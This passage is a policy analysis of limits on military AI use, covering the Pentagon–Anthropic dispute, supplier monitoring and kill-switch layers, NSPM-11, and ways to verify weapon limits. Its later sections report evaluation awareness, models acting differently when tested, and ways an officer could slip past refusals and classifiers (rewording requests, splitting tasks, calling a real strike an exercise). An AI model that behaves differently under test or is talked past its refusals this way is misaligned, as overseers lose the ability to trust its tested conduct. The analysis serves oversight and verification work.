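The published weapons clause was not improved in the same way. An equivalent sentence might have barred the system from selecting or engaging targets, directly or through other software, unless an operator had approved each one. The Pentagon would have had good reason to resist that, because it would rule out some missile defences. Still, the surveillance wording shows that the Pentagon would accept a specific limit from one supplier within days of blacklisting another. The Pentagon can reply that it gave up nothing lawful, because it considers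 mass domestic surveillance illegal anyway.

### What happens after a breach

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated its terms, "as with any contract". It mentions no fine, arbitrator or outside inspector.

Termination would hurt the Pentagon only as much as switching suppliers would. In June 2026 the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). With several suppliers competing, losing one may cause some months of disruption. A government that badly wanted the forbidden use in wartime might accept that disruption even if the breach were certain to be discovered.

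A supplier also takes a risk by enforcing its limits. According to Henderson, the majority's reading of the 2018 law covers any contractor "willing and able to enforce" restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. If she is right, a company that threatened to terminate its contract over a forbidden strike could be designated next. The June 2026 memorandum on military AI also bars suppliers from disabling models already in use.

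OpenAI would first have to learn of the breach. The work is classified, so the people most likely to notice are military users and OpenAI's cleared engineers, and neither group is allowed to tell the public. Congress or an inspector general could find out if they asked the right questions. The public would probably find out only through a leak, or if OpenAI ended the contract and explained why, as far as secrecy rules allowed. Anthropic's contract was no better, because its restrictions on the Pentagon were purely contractual and the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

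Much less is public about the terms that other suppliers accepted. Hegseth's January order requires the lawful-use clause in every new AI contract, and he told Amodei that other vendors had raised no such concerns, which suggests that they accepted the clause. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. It is unclear whether Google or xAI asked for the surveillance wording or obtained it.

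### Should a supplier have a say at all?

The government's best argument is that elected officials should decide what the military may do. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which funds them and writes the laws they must obey. Amodei is not accountable to those voters. If Anthropic's terms forbid an operation that Congress permits and the president orders, a private company has in effect changed the law of war for the United States without a vote. Hegseth complained that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

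People who like Anthropic's two restrictions might object to others. A supplier might forbid the use of its model to defend Taiwan, or to help a country that its owners dislike. Only a handful of companies can build the most capable models, so their preferences could matter far more than those of a company that makes boots. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, seems to accept that suppliers should not decide which military operations their models support. He told employees in March that they might approve of one operation and not another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt.

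The government's other argument is that soldiers need tools that work. A pilot can plan around a missile's known range, but nobody can list every situation in which a model trained on general principles might refuse, and an officer under attack cannot wait for a supplier to interpret its policy. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority later wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

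Contractors had also built Claude into their own products. The Pentagon would have had to examine each use to find out which might fail, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably prefer a "clean break". Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful uses.

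Anthropic's defenders can reply that its restrictions were an ordinary condition of sale, not a veto, because the Pentagon could still carry out the operation with another model or with none. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to a different supplier. This reply is weaker if no other model is good enough, and Hegseth himself had described Claude's capabilities as "exquisite".

The democratic argument also depends on the public's representatives having decided what counts as "lawful". Congress has never passed a law on when a machine may select and kill people. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote and can replace. For autonomous weapons, "any lawful use" therefore comes close to meaning any use the Pentagon allows itself, within the general laws of war. If Congress set the limits, suppliers would have a much weaker claim to set their own.

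A supplier that says its model is not ready to choose targets gives the military useful information about how dependable the model is. The government tested every Claude model before using it and may disagree based on its own tests, but leaving the restriction out of the contract would not have made Claude better at distinguishing soldiers from civilians.

The government's case gives the Pentagon a strong reason to refuse restrictive terms and buy from another supplier, and few critics deny its right to do so. But the case for labelling a supplier a security risk is weaker, because the Pentagon could have avoided the restrictions by not buying Claude. For now, however, the D.C. Circuit has held that the 2018 law permits the label.

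### Was Anthropic's refusal a costly signal?

Anthropic's refusal would have been more expensive for an insincere company to imitate than anything else an AI company has done about military use. Hegseth had named the penalty three days before the deadline, so Anthropic knew what it was risking. It later told the court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from military-related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation.

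These are the company's own estimates, and it had a reason to make them large in a lawsuit. Its executives may also have thought that Hegseth was bluffing. But even if they saw only a one-in-four chance that he would carry out the threat, and expected to lose $4 billion if he did, the expected loss would have been $1 billion, five times the maximum value of the July 2025 agreement.

Refusing also brought Anthropic publicity and may have pleased employees and customers who dislike military AI. Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for public relations. An insincere company might have refused if it expected these benefits to exceed the loss. That expectation seems unlikely here, because Reuters described Anthropic as preparing its first public share sale, and investors tend to dislike a fight with the government.

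The refusal is good evidence that in February 2026 Anthropic's leaders cared about the two restrictions, or at least about not being seen to abandon them, but it is weak evidence of what they will do later. The losses continue for as long as the company refuses, and it could recover some of them by accepting a lawful-use clause, so it is still under pressure to accept one.

Anthropic's refusal also does not show that the military kept to the restrictions while they were in force, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. It does not show that the company is generally reluctant to help with military operations either. Novak (2026) reports in *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic* that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations in June, and that the company had placed about half a dozen engineers there. This broke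 no promise, because Anthropic's policy for government customers had allowed such operations before the dispute.

OpenAI won business by signing its agreement, so the agreement was not a costly signal. OpenAI may still be sincere. It may believe that engineers inside the Pentagon can prevent more harm than a company that has left, and it publicly opposed the designation of its rival.

The dispute is weak evidence of what the Pentagon wanted to do with Claude, because Hegseth would have made the same demand whether he had autonomous weapons in mind or objected on principle to any supplier setting limits.

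## Can a supplier see or stop a forbidden use after delivery?

A supplier whose contract forbids a use still needs to be able to detect that use, and to change or withhold the product to prevent it. Software companies can usually do both because they run the servers their customers connect to. Armed forces often insist on running the software themselves, for good security reasons, and the supplier then loses most of its control.

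### Six layers of control

An AI company can try to enforce a limit through the model's training, classifiers, usage logs, account control, updates and staff on site.

A company trains a model to refuse certain requests. The refusals become part of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, so every copy of the model includes them. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow broader principles, such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm.

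A model can refuse a forbidden use only if that use is evident from its input. If an officer uploads a drone photograph and asks which vehicles are tanks, the input is the same whether the answer will go into an intelligence report or to a missile launcher. A customer who has the model's weights may also be able to remove the refusals by retraining it.

A supplier that controls access to its model can detect and stop some forbidden uses. Classifiers, which are separate programs, score how likely requests and answers are to break a rule, and can block a suspicious request or just record it. Usage logs show who asked for what, and when. The supplier can also suspend a customer's account. By its own account, Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and shut down state-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to misuse Claude.

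A supplier can add restrictions through updates and withhold the next version from a customer who breaks the rules. Withholding a version takes time to have an effect, but it disadvantages the customer more with AI than with most software because models become outdated within months. Staff on site can ask questions and notice things that a classifier would miss, if the customer lets them into the rooms where the relevant work happens.

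| Layer | In a data centre the supplier runs | On the customer's closed network | On the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Works | Works unless the customer retrains the model | Works unless the customer retrains the model |
| Classifiers | Supplier sees the scores and can block requests | Can run, but the customer controls them | Can run if the hardware is good enough, but the customer controls them |
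| Usage logs | Supplier can read them if its privacy terms allow | Customer holds them | Customer holds them, if the weapon survives |
| Account control | Supplier can suspend users | None | None |
| Updates | Supplier can make them at any time | Customer decides whether to install them | Customer decides whether to install them |
| Staff | Can investigate any log they may read | See what the customer shows them | None during a mission |

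### What a court found about Claude Gov

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work, since March 2025. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described in detail how little control Anthropic had over the models.

The commercial version of Claude has classifiers that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything or change what the model does. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the military's prompts. The court called the usage policy for Pentagon work a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means.

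Once Anthropic hands a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the model stays as it is, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each replacement before anyone may use it, partly with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

Most of these facts came from Anthropic's executives, who wanted to show that the company could not sabotage a military operation. But the government, which had possession of the systems, did not dispute the evidence. To defend itself against the charge that it was a security risk, Anthropic had to prove that it could not enforce its two restrictions. It could honestly promise not to agree to the use of Claude in lethal autonomous warfare, but it could not promise that such use would never happen.

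Claude Gov's training could still obstruct military use. According to Lawfare, the government told the court that undisclosed guardrails could endanger troops and civilians. That concern is consistent with the court's findings, because a model may unexpectedly refuse some requests yet be unable to detect a breach of contract.

### OpenAI's safeguards

If OpenAI has described its agreement with the Pentagon accurately, it has much more control than Anthropic had. Its cloud-only deployment excludes edge devices, such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI also says it keeps full discretion over its safety software, including classifiers it runs and updates itself. In OpenAI's view, this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines.

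None of these arrangements appears in the part of the contract that OpenAI published, so outsiders can't tell which ones the Pentagon is legally bound to accept and which it could ask OpenAI to drop.

Cloud deployment also does not guarantee that a supplier can see or stop a forbidden use. Claude Gov ran on other companies' cloud platforms, and Anthropic could not see into them. OpenAI's control depends on who administers the servers, who receives the classifiers' scores, and whether a classifier may block a request during an operation. OpenAI did not specify these points in its announcement.

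OpenAI also says that its staff are "in the loop". The staff help the government use the models and make them safer. Nothing suggests that an OpenAI employee approves each strike, though readers may take the phrase that way in a discussion of weapons.

### Could a model in the cloud direct a weapon?

OpenAI argues that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons, because that would require edge deployment, which means running the models on the weapon itself. But the Pentagon's definition of such weapons doesn't depend on where the computer is. A drone could send pictures to a data centre, receive a choice of target and attack. If nobody had to approve the choice, the drone and the data centre would together form an autonomous weapon system. The D.C. Circuit described something similar when it wrote that Claude could be set up to identify a military target, determine that it met the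 criteria for attack and launch a strike.

Delay makes this difficult for some weapons but not others. Suppose a drone compresses a picture to 100 kilobytes and sends it over a one-megabit-per-second link, which takes 0.8 seconds. The round trip through a high-orbit satellite adds about 0.6 seconds, and the model takes three seconds to answer. In those 4.4 seconds, a truck travelling at 60 km/h moves 73 metres.

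That is too slow for steering the final dive. But simple tracking software on the drone could follow the truck once the model had picked it, much as a Switchblade can follow a target its operator picked. A parked aircraft would still be in the same place. The model could also pass a list of targets to another program that controls the drones, or write recognition software that the military installs on them. In the last case, OpenAI's model would never leave the data centre, and a classifier might detect only ordinary programming work.

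OpenAI's argument still has some merit. An army that expects jamming will want a drone that works without a link, and a gun that defends a ship against missiles cannot wait four seconds for a server to respond. Cloud-only deployment therefore rules out some of the most likely uses, and the rest have to pass through servers where someone might notice them.

What a model can do after delivery also depends on how contractors connect it to other systems. A source told Scientific American that Claude was not connected to "effectors", so it could not issue a weapon command. This is a real barrier, but the military or a contractor could remove it by connecting the model's output to another program. OpenAI says it is confident that its models cannot end up powering autonomous weapons. A safer claim is that running the models in the cloud makes this use harder and more likely to leave a trace.

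### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show that a supplier may know little even about what happens on its own servers. Microsoft said in its May 2025 *Statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents, and so far found no evidence that anyone had used its Azure cloud or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza.

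Fortune reported that Microsoft also conceded it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices, or know about use through other cloud companies. The review's finding of no evidence therefore means little for uses Microsoft could not see. The company did not answer when asked whether it had consulted the Israeli military during the review.

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, with +972 Magazine and the Israeli outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military spy agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud for mass surveillance. According to GeekWire, the unit stored and processed millions of Palestinian civilians' phone calls each day. Because this happened on Microsoft's own cloud, the company could not blame a closed customer network for its failure to notice the surveillance.

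Microsoft began a second review and, 50 days after the Guardian's report, "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Smith, 2025). In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the reviewers had not read the customer's files because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. They had looked at Microsoft's own business records, including how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain.

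Microsoft could then cut off the storage and AI services because it ran them. But it kept other business with the ministry, and intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. The digital-rights group EFF reasonably welcomed the decision as a positive step, but the surveillance may have continued elsewhere.

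Use in weapons would be harder to detect this way. Recordings of millions of calls take up a lot of storage, which shows up on a bill, but a request to choose a target may be no larger than an email.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, which runs the Starlink satellite internet service, had much more power over how Ukraine used it. The company has to know roughly where each terminal is in order to connect it, and it can refuse service to an area or an account without reading anyone's messages.

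In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink offensively and had taken steps to limit its use for controlling drones. She did not explain the steps. They were at most partly effective, since Ukrainian forces kept using Starlink with some attack drones.

Ukraine's experience also shows why armed forces fear this kind of control. In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to provide coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet by sea drones, and Elon Musk refused. Musk later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers to cut coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022, and that troops lost contact with their drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Even if SpaceX is right, the Crimean refusal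 meant that a private citizen had decided whether an ally's attack could go ahead.

Cutting a link may not stop the weapon. If a drone's software lets it choose a target after losing contact, a supplier that cuts the connection removes the human operator's control and leaves the drone to attack by itself. The same could happen with a drone controlled by a model in the cloud.

SpaceX later used similar powers in Ukraine's favour. In February 2026, after Russia had fitted Starlink terminals to attack drones, the company worked with Ukraine's defence ministry to block terminals in Ukraine that were not on an approved list. By then the US government had reduced its dependence on Musk's decisions. According to Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, SpaceX had agreed to let the US military control some of the Starlink service in Ukraine.

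### NSPM-11

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*) aims to deny suppliers this kind of power over American forces. It orders government agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able to prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Because its orders are to agencies, the memorandum reaches companies mainly through their contracts.

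The word "capability" makes this rule strict, because agencies are supposed to eliminate a company's power to switch off a model even if the company has never threatened to use it. The sentence is less clear about whether approval applies only to modifications or to all of the listed acts. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) supports the broader reading, since it describes the aim as stopping anyone from disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval".

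Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. One disagreement would probably not be enough to require termination. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The Council on Foreign Relations summarised the central demand as no "kill switches", with termination as the last resort.

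The same policies forbid agencies from conducting unlawful surveillance, so in principle a company that repeatedly helped with it could lose its contracts as well. But the memorandum gives nobody a right to sue, and the government would have to enforce that rule against its own partners. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, which may contain further rules.

The memorandum is hard to reconcile with the safeguards OpenAI had described three months earlier. A classifier prevents a use of the system when it blocks an officer's request, and a company that runs the servers can presumably turn them off. The Pentagon could keep the arrangement by approving every update to the classifiers, but OpenAI would then lose full discretion over them. If the Pentagon instead took over the servers or kept its own copy of the model, OpenAI would be in much the same position as Anthropic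 was with Claude Gov.

The government has good reasons for the rule. Soldiers need tools that work, and an enemy who hacked the supplier or bribed one of its engineers could use an off switch at a critical moment. The memorandum's reference to adversaries covers this danger, which exists even if the supplier is loyal.

A supplier's public promise is more credible if the supplier can stop the customer from breaking it. A military has reason to refuse the supplier that power, because its forces would then depend on the supplier's judgment and security. The memorandum requires that military AI be controllable, and defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. But it leaves that control with the government, which would then be policing its own use.

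### Seeing without stopping

The published text of NSPM-11 restricts a company's power to stop or change a system, but does not forbid the company from monitoring it. A supplier could therefore give up the ability to switch its model off and ask to see how the military uses it. Claude Gov already has a monitor that scores prompts and cannot interfere. The main change would be to let someone outside the chain of command see the scores, such as an inspector or supplier staff with security clearances.

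An example with invented numbers shows why a military might accept this more readily than blocking. Suppose users send a million requests a day, of which ten break a limit. A classifier flags 90% of the forbidden requests and 0.1% of the permitted ones, so each day it flags nine forbidden requests and about 1,000 permitted ones. If it blocked everything it flagged, it would interrupt about 1,000 permitted tasks, some of them perhaps in combat. If it only recorded the flagged requests, 11 reviewers could spend five minutes on each without delaying anyone.

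A monitor that misses most breaches can still detect repeated misuse. If it has a 20% chance of catching each forbidden request, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of catching at least one of ten. This assumes the chances are independent, which they would not be if an officer had learned to word requests to avoid detection. The officer might also carry out the forbidden step in other software that nobody monitors.

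The military would worry that its prompts could reveal what it knows and whom it plans to attack. Reviewers could read the prompts inside a secure building and send out only the number of suspected breaches. The supplier would also need a way to respond to a breach, such as complaining to a named official, refusing to provide the next version, or ending the contract after a notice period. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Claude, so six months' notice would match its estimate of how long a replacement takes.

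These remedies would not endanger an operation already under way, but they would not save anyone from a forbidden strike in the meantime either.

A supplier could also train refusals into a model before delivery and disclose all of them to the military, which would test them and either accept the model or buy another. Because the model would not change after delivery, the supplier would have no continuing power over that version, and the military would have less reason to fear hidden guardrails. Such a refusal could work for a direct request to issue a firing command, which a model can recognise, but not for the officer's question about which vehicles are tanks.

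## What would it take to verify a limit on a weapon's behaviour?

A military that accepts a supplier's limit, or sets its own, still has to convince other people that the limit works. Engineers can test the weapon, keep records that nobody can secretly change, prove that its software obeys a rule, or evaluate the AI model inside it.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a maker promises that its drone will attack without an operator's authorisation in fewer than one mission in 1,000. Testers fly n missions and see no such attack. If the true chance of one is q on each mission, and the missions are independent, the chance of a completely clean run is (1 − q)ⁿ. The testers want the largest q that could still plausibly have produced a clean run, so they set that chance at 5%:

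(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the rate were higher, fewer than one such test series in 20 would have no failures. A single failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n.

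| Limit to demonstrate | Missions needed with no failures | Missions needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

At 20 missions a day, 3,000 missions take 150 days and 30,000 take more than four years. The Pentagon tested almost 67,000 mines and none stayed live, which by the rule of three shows that fewer than about one in 22,000 would do so under test conditions. It would have needed to test about three billion mines without a failure to demonstrate the one-in-a-billion failure rate that its claims implied.

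The rule also assumes that test conditions resemble wartime conditions, and the field failure rates of mines and bomblets showed how wrong this assumption can be. Suppose the drone always waits for authorisation when its radio link is good, but attacks without it in one in 20 missions where jamming corrupts the link. If a tenth of wartime missions meet such jamming, the overall rate is 0.1 × 0.05, or one in 200, which is five times the promised limit. Testers could fly a million missions with a good link without discovering the fault. An enemy who noticed it could jam every mission and raise the rate to one in 20.

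Software tests are often less independent than they look, because every copy of a program makes the same mistake in the same situation. If testers fly 100 missions in each of 30 settings, and the setting alone determines whether the drone fails, they have run only 30 independent trials. If they see no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent missions would give.

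Inspectors can reduce these problems by taking drones at random from an army's stocks and choosing the scenarios after the maker has frozen the software. If an update might affect the limit, the count of tests has to start again. Even excellent tests cover only the mode the drone was in during testing.

### Sealing the record of an attack

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking real attacks instead. Both belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. They accepted that nobody could verify the absence of an autonomous mode in a weapon's software, and that no army would allow the attempt. They wanted each army to keep evidence that a person had ordered each attack, in a form the army could not alter later.

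The scheme relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file of any length. Changing one bit of the file produces a very different hash. With a modern hash function, nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long recording from its hash or make a second recording with the same hash.

An invented attack by a remotely operated armed vehicle shows how the parts fit together:

1. The operator inserts a physical key that holds a personal identity code. At 10:42:05 the operator selects a truck on the screen, and at 10:42:31 orders the attack.
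2. The console saves a recording of the period up to and including the order. It contains the pictures the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands and screen, both commands, and the identity codes of the operator and the responsible commander.
3. A device on the console calculates the recording's hash and stores it with the time, 10:42:31. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design is open to everyone.
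4. The vehicle fires at 10:42:33. A second glass box on the vehicle detects the shot and stores the time and a hash of the vehicle's own data. It also receives the console's hash and time stamp by radio, which shows that the two were in contact.
5. In June, inspectors from a treaty organisation check that both boxes work and copy the hashes and times. The army keeps the recordings.
6. In August, villagers say that a robot killed a family in the truck. The inspectors ask for the recording, calculate its hash and compare it with the one they copied in June.

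If the hashes match, nobody has edited the recording since the attack. The inspectors can see that the operator ordered the attack 26 seconds after selecting the truck and two seconds before the shot. They can also see what was on the screen, information that outsiders still lack about the strike on the school in Minab.

An army might want such records for its own protection. When Turkey and STM denied that Kargu-2 drones had attacked autonomously in Libya, they could offer only their word. A sealed recording of an operator's order would have been much better evidence.

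### What a sealed record leaves out

A false record can pass a hash check, which shows only that the file has not changed since it was hashed. A computer with a copy of the operator's code might send the order while a camera films an actor at the console. Gubrud and Altmann conceded that proving a command came from a particular person is difficult, and claimed only that forging the evidence could be made hard. Generated video has made forgery easier since 2013. An army would now need cameras that digitally sign their pictures as they record, and inspectors would have to check that nobody had put a screen in front of the lens.

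An army can also leave an attack out of its records. The proposal requires it to register every remotely operated weapon, but a secret drone without a glass box produces no hash to compare. Inspectors might catch some omissions by counting ammunition. If a unit has used 500 missiles but stored only 480 hashes, it would have to explain the other 20 missiles. Engineers could also include the previous record's hash in each new record, so that removing a record would break the chain.

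The scheme suits a vehicle that fires a missile and returns. A loitering munition destroys its own glass box when it hits the target, which leaves only the box on the console. Jamming may also prevent the vehicle from receiving the console's hash, so a missing hash could have an innocent explanation, but an operator could also falsely blame jamming for it.

An enemy who stole the treaty organisation's database could learn how often an army fires and when, because each hash comes with a time stamp. The paper's claim that a thief would find only "strings of gibberish" is therefore too optimistic. The army could instead combine each day's hashes into one and publish only that. Nobody could then count the attacks, and the army still couldn't discard a record undetected before the inspectors' next visit.

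Opening a record is also awkward, since an inspector needs the whole file to check a single hash. If the army wants to show the operator's order but hide the drone's camera picture, its engineers have to hash the parts separately and then hash the list of results. The army can then reveal one part, and the inspector can check it against the list. An army could still refuse to open anything, which would be suspicious, but an innocent army might also refuse in order to protect a source.

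The operator's judgment is the hardest part to verify. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to tell soldiers from civilians "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". Few armies would accept that today, because it would apparently rule out most of what Maven does. A less demanding treaty could use the recordings to measure how long operators took and what they looked at, but an operator can look at an image for five minutes and still misunderstand it.

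### Proving a rule about software

Records help after an attack. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program obeys a rule, can rule out some unauthorised attacks beforehand.

An engineer could enforce the rule "no fire command without an operator's authorisation" with a small program, a gate, between a drone's recognition software and its firing circuit. The gate records whether it holds a valid authorisation, and this record starts as "no". Only one routine can change it to "yes", and only after checking that a message carries the operator's digital signature and names the current target. If the record is "yes", the firing routine sends the command and resets the record to "no". Changing the target also resets it.

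To prove the rule, the engineer first shows that it holds when the program starts, and then that if it holds before any instruction, it also holds afterwards. The rule therefore holds after any number of instructions, whatever messages arrive and in whatever order. A separate program called a proof checker confirms every step. Unlike a test, the proof covers situations that nobody thought of trying, provided they fit its assumptions.

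The checker rejects invalid proofs, so a reader does not have to trust whoever wrote them. This matters now that AI models write proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Such proofs used to take experts years, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this project took a few weeks.

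The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude took 239 of these tests and proved that each test program would finish normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, patching bugs it found along the way. A proof checker called Rocq confirmed the results, and Anthropic is publishing part of the material. Anthropic has an interest in advertising its model, but that matters less than usual because anyone can rerun the checker on the published proofs.

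*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes another team's proof, which covers the whole run of a program on 64-bit x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers. Like Claude, the team worked on the finished machine code. An inspector should prefer a proof about machine code, because the tool that translates source code into machine code can introduce errors that a proof about the source code would miss.

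The proofs also cover less than the word "proof" suggests. Anthropic's project covered programs that do one thing at a time, whereas a drone's computer must handle several sensors and radios at once. It also relied on a simplified model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system, and it did not show that the libraries were free of other bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing down the right rule and the right model of the system. Their company sells this kind of work, but the point is sound.

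"Fire command", for example, has a clear meaning for a sentry gun. For a loitering munition, the rule would have to cover steering as well, because a proof about the detonator would not rule out the drone ramming a car. "Operator's authorisation" is just as hard to define, because the gate can check only for a valid signature. If an army gives the signing key to another program, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon even though its gate still follows the proven rule.

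### Checking which program is running

A proof about one program is no use if the drone runs another. Hardware attestation is a way to check which programs the drone has loaded. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip, and when the drone's computer starts, the chip calculates a hash of each program it loads. An inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip uses its key to sign the number together with the hashes, and the inspector compares the hashes with that of the proven gate. The random number prevents the army from replaying an old answer.

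Attestation therefore connects the proof to a particular drone at a particular time. It doesn't show what the army will load later, though the gate's glass box could request a new signature before each mission. It also depends on the chip's key staying secret. A government may be able to extract the key in a good laboratory, or may have ordered the manufacturer to keep a copy. And the army could bypass the gate by wiring a second computer to the firing circuit, so an inspector would have to examine the wiring too.

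A customer using a large AI model in a data centre can't tell from an answer which model produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system in which a provider publicly commits to one model and can then attach to each answer a short cryptographic proof that this model produced it. A military could use something similar to show that the model which ranked its targets was the one inspectors had tested.

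A proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as the answer, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. If the answer takes three seconds, the same machines need roughly four or five minutes to prove it, which is too slow for a missile attack but fast enough for a later audit. The provider could instead seal all its answers and let an inspector pick 1% at random for proof, which would increase its total computing by 70% to 95%. By the rule of three, a provider that had secretly switched models for 300 answers would have a 95% chance of being caught.

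The Patriot crew that mistook a British jet for a missile in 2003 would have passed all these checks, because a person authorised the launch and the right software was running.

### Why good behaviour in tests may not carry over

Nobody knows how to write a comparable proof for the recognition software itself. An engineer would first have to define a tank in terms of pixels, and engineers train neural networks because they cannot do that. Nobody knows how to write such a proof for a language model that is supposed to refuse to direct autonomous weapons either, so testers can only give it example requests and check whether it refuses.

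Suppose a model refuses all 3,000 forbidden requests in a test. The rule of three puts its failure rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but only for requests like those in the test. An officer in a war will use other words, upload real pictures and perhaps split the task into harmless-looking steps. After a refusal, the officer can also rephrase and try again. If a model refuses 99.9% of requests and the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed.

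The model may also behave differently in a test because it can tell it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's assessment of the dangers from its own models, lists this among its limitations and accepts that it may be more common than the company believes. It also acknowledges that harmful behaviour that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find than expected. An example would be a model that behaves well on a test range but badly in a war.

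A model can also mistake a real operation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside computer systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a faulty setup had put them online. A model often has no way to check what people tell it about its situation, so an officer might get past a refusal by describing a real strike as an exercise. Even a developer with full access to its own logs may overlook a breach, as Anthropic did when its first search of its records missed one of the four cases.

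Retraining makes earlier test results unreliable. Every round of training changes the model's weights, and a change meant to improve its reading of drone pictures may also weaken its refusals. The tester has no simple way to tell from the new weights which results still hold, so the tests have to be repeated. If a military retrains the model on a closed network, the supplier cannot repeat them. Attestation can at least show that the weights have changed, because their hash will be different.

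### Outside review of a developer's claim

An outsider who can't run all the tests may still judge whether the developer's evidence supports its claim. The evaluation group METR did this with an Anthropic report arguing that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. A supplier would need similar evidence to claim that its model will not misuse a weapon, though METR's review did not concern weapons.

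In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment in these settings was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards were good. They called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because a safety claim that depends on a model's limited abilities weakens as models improve. The same is true of a supplier's promise that its AI is too unreliable to select targets.

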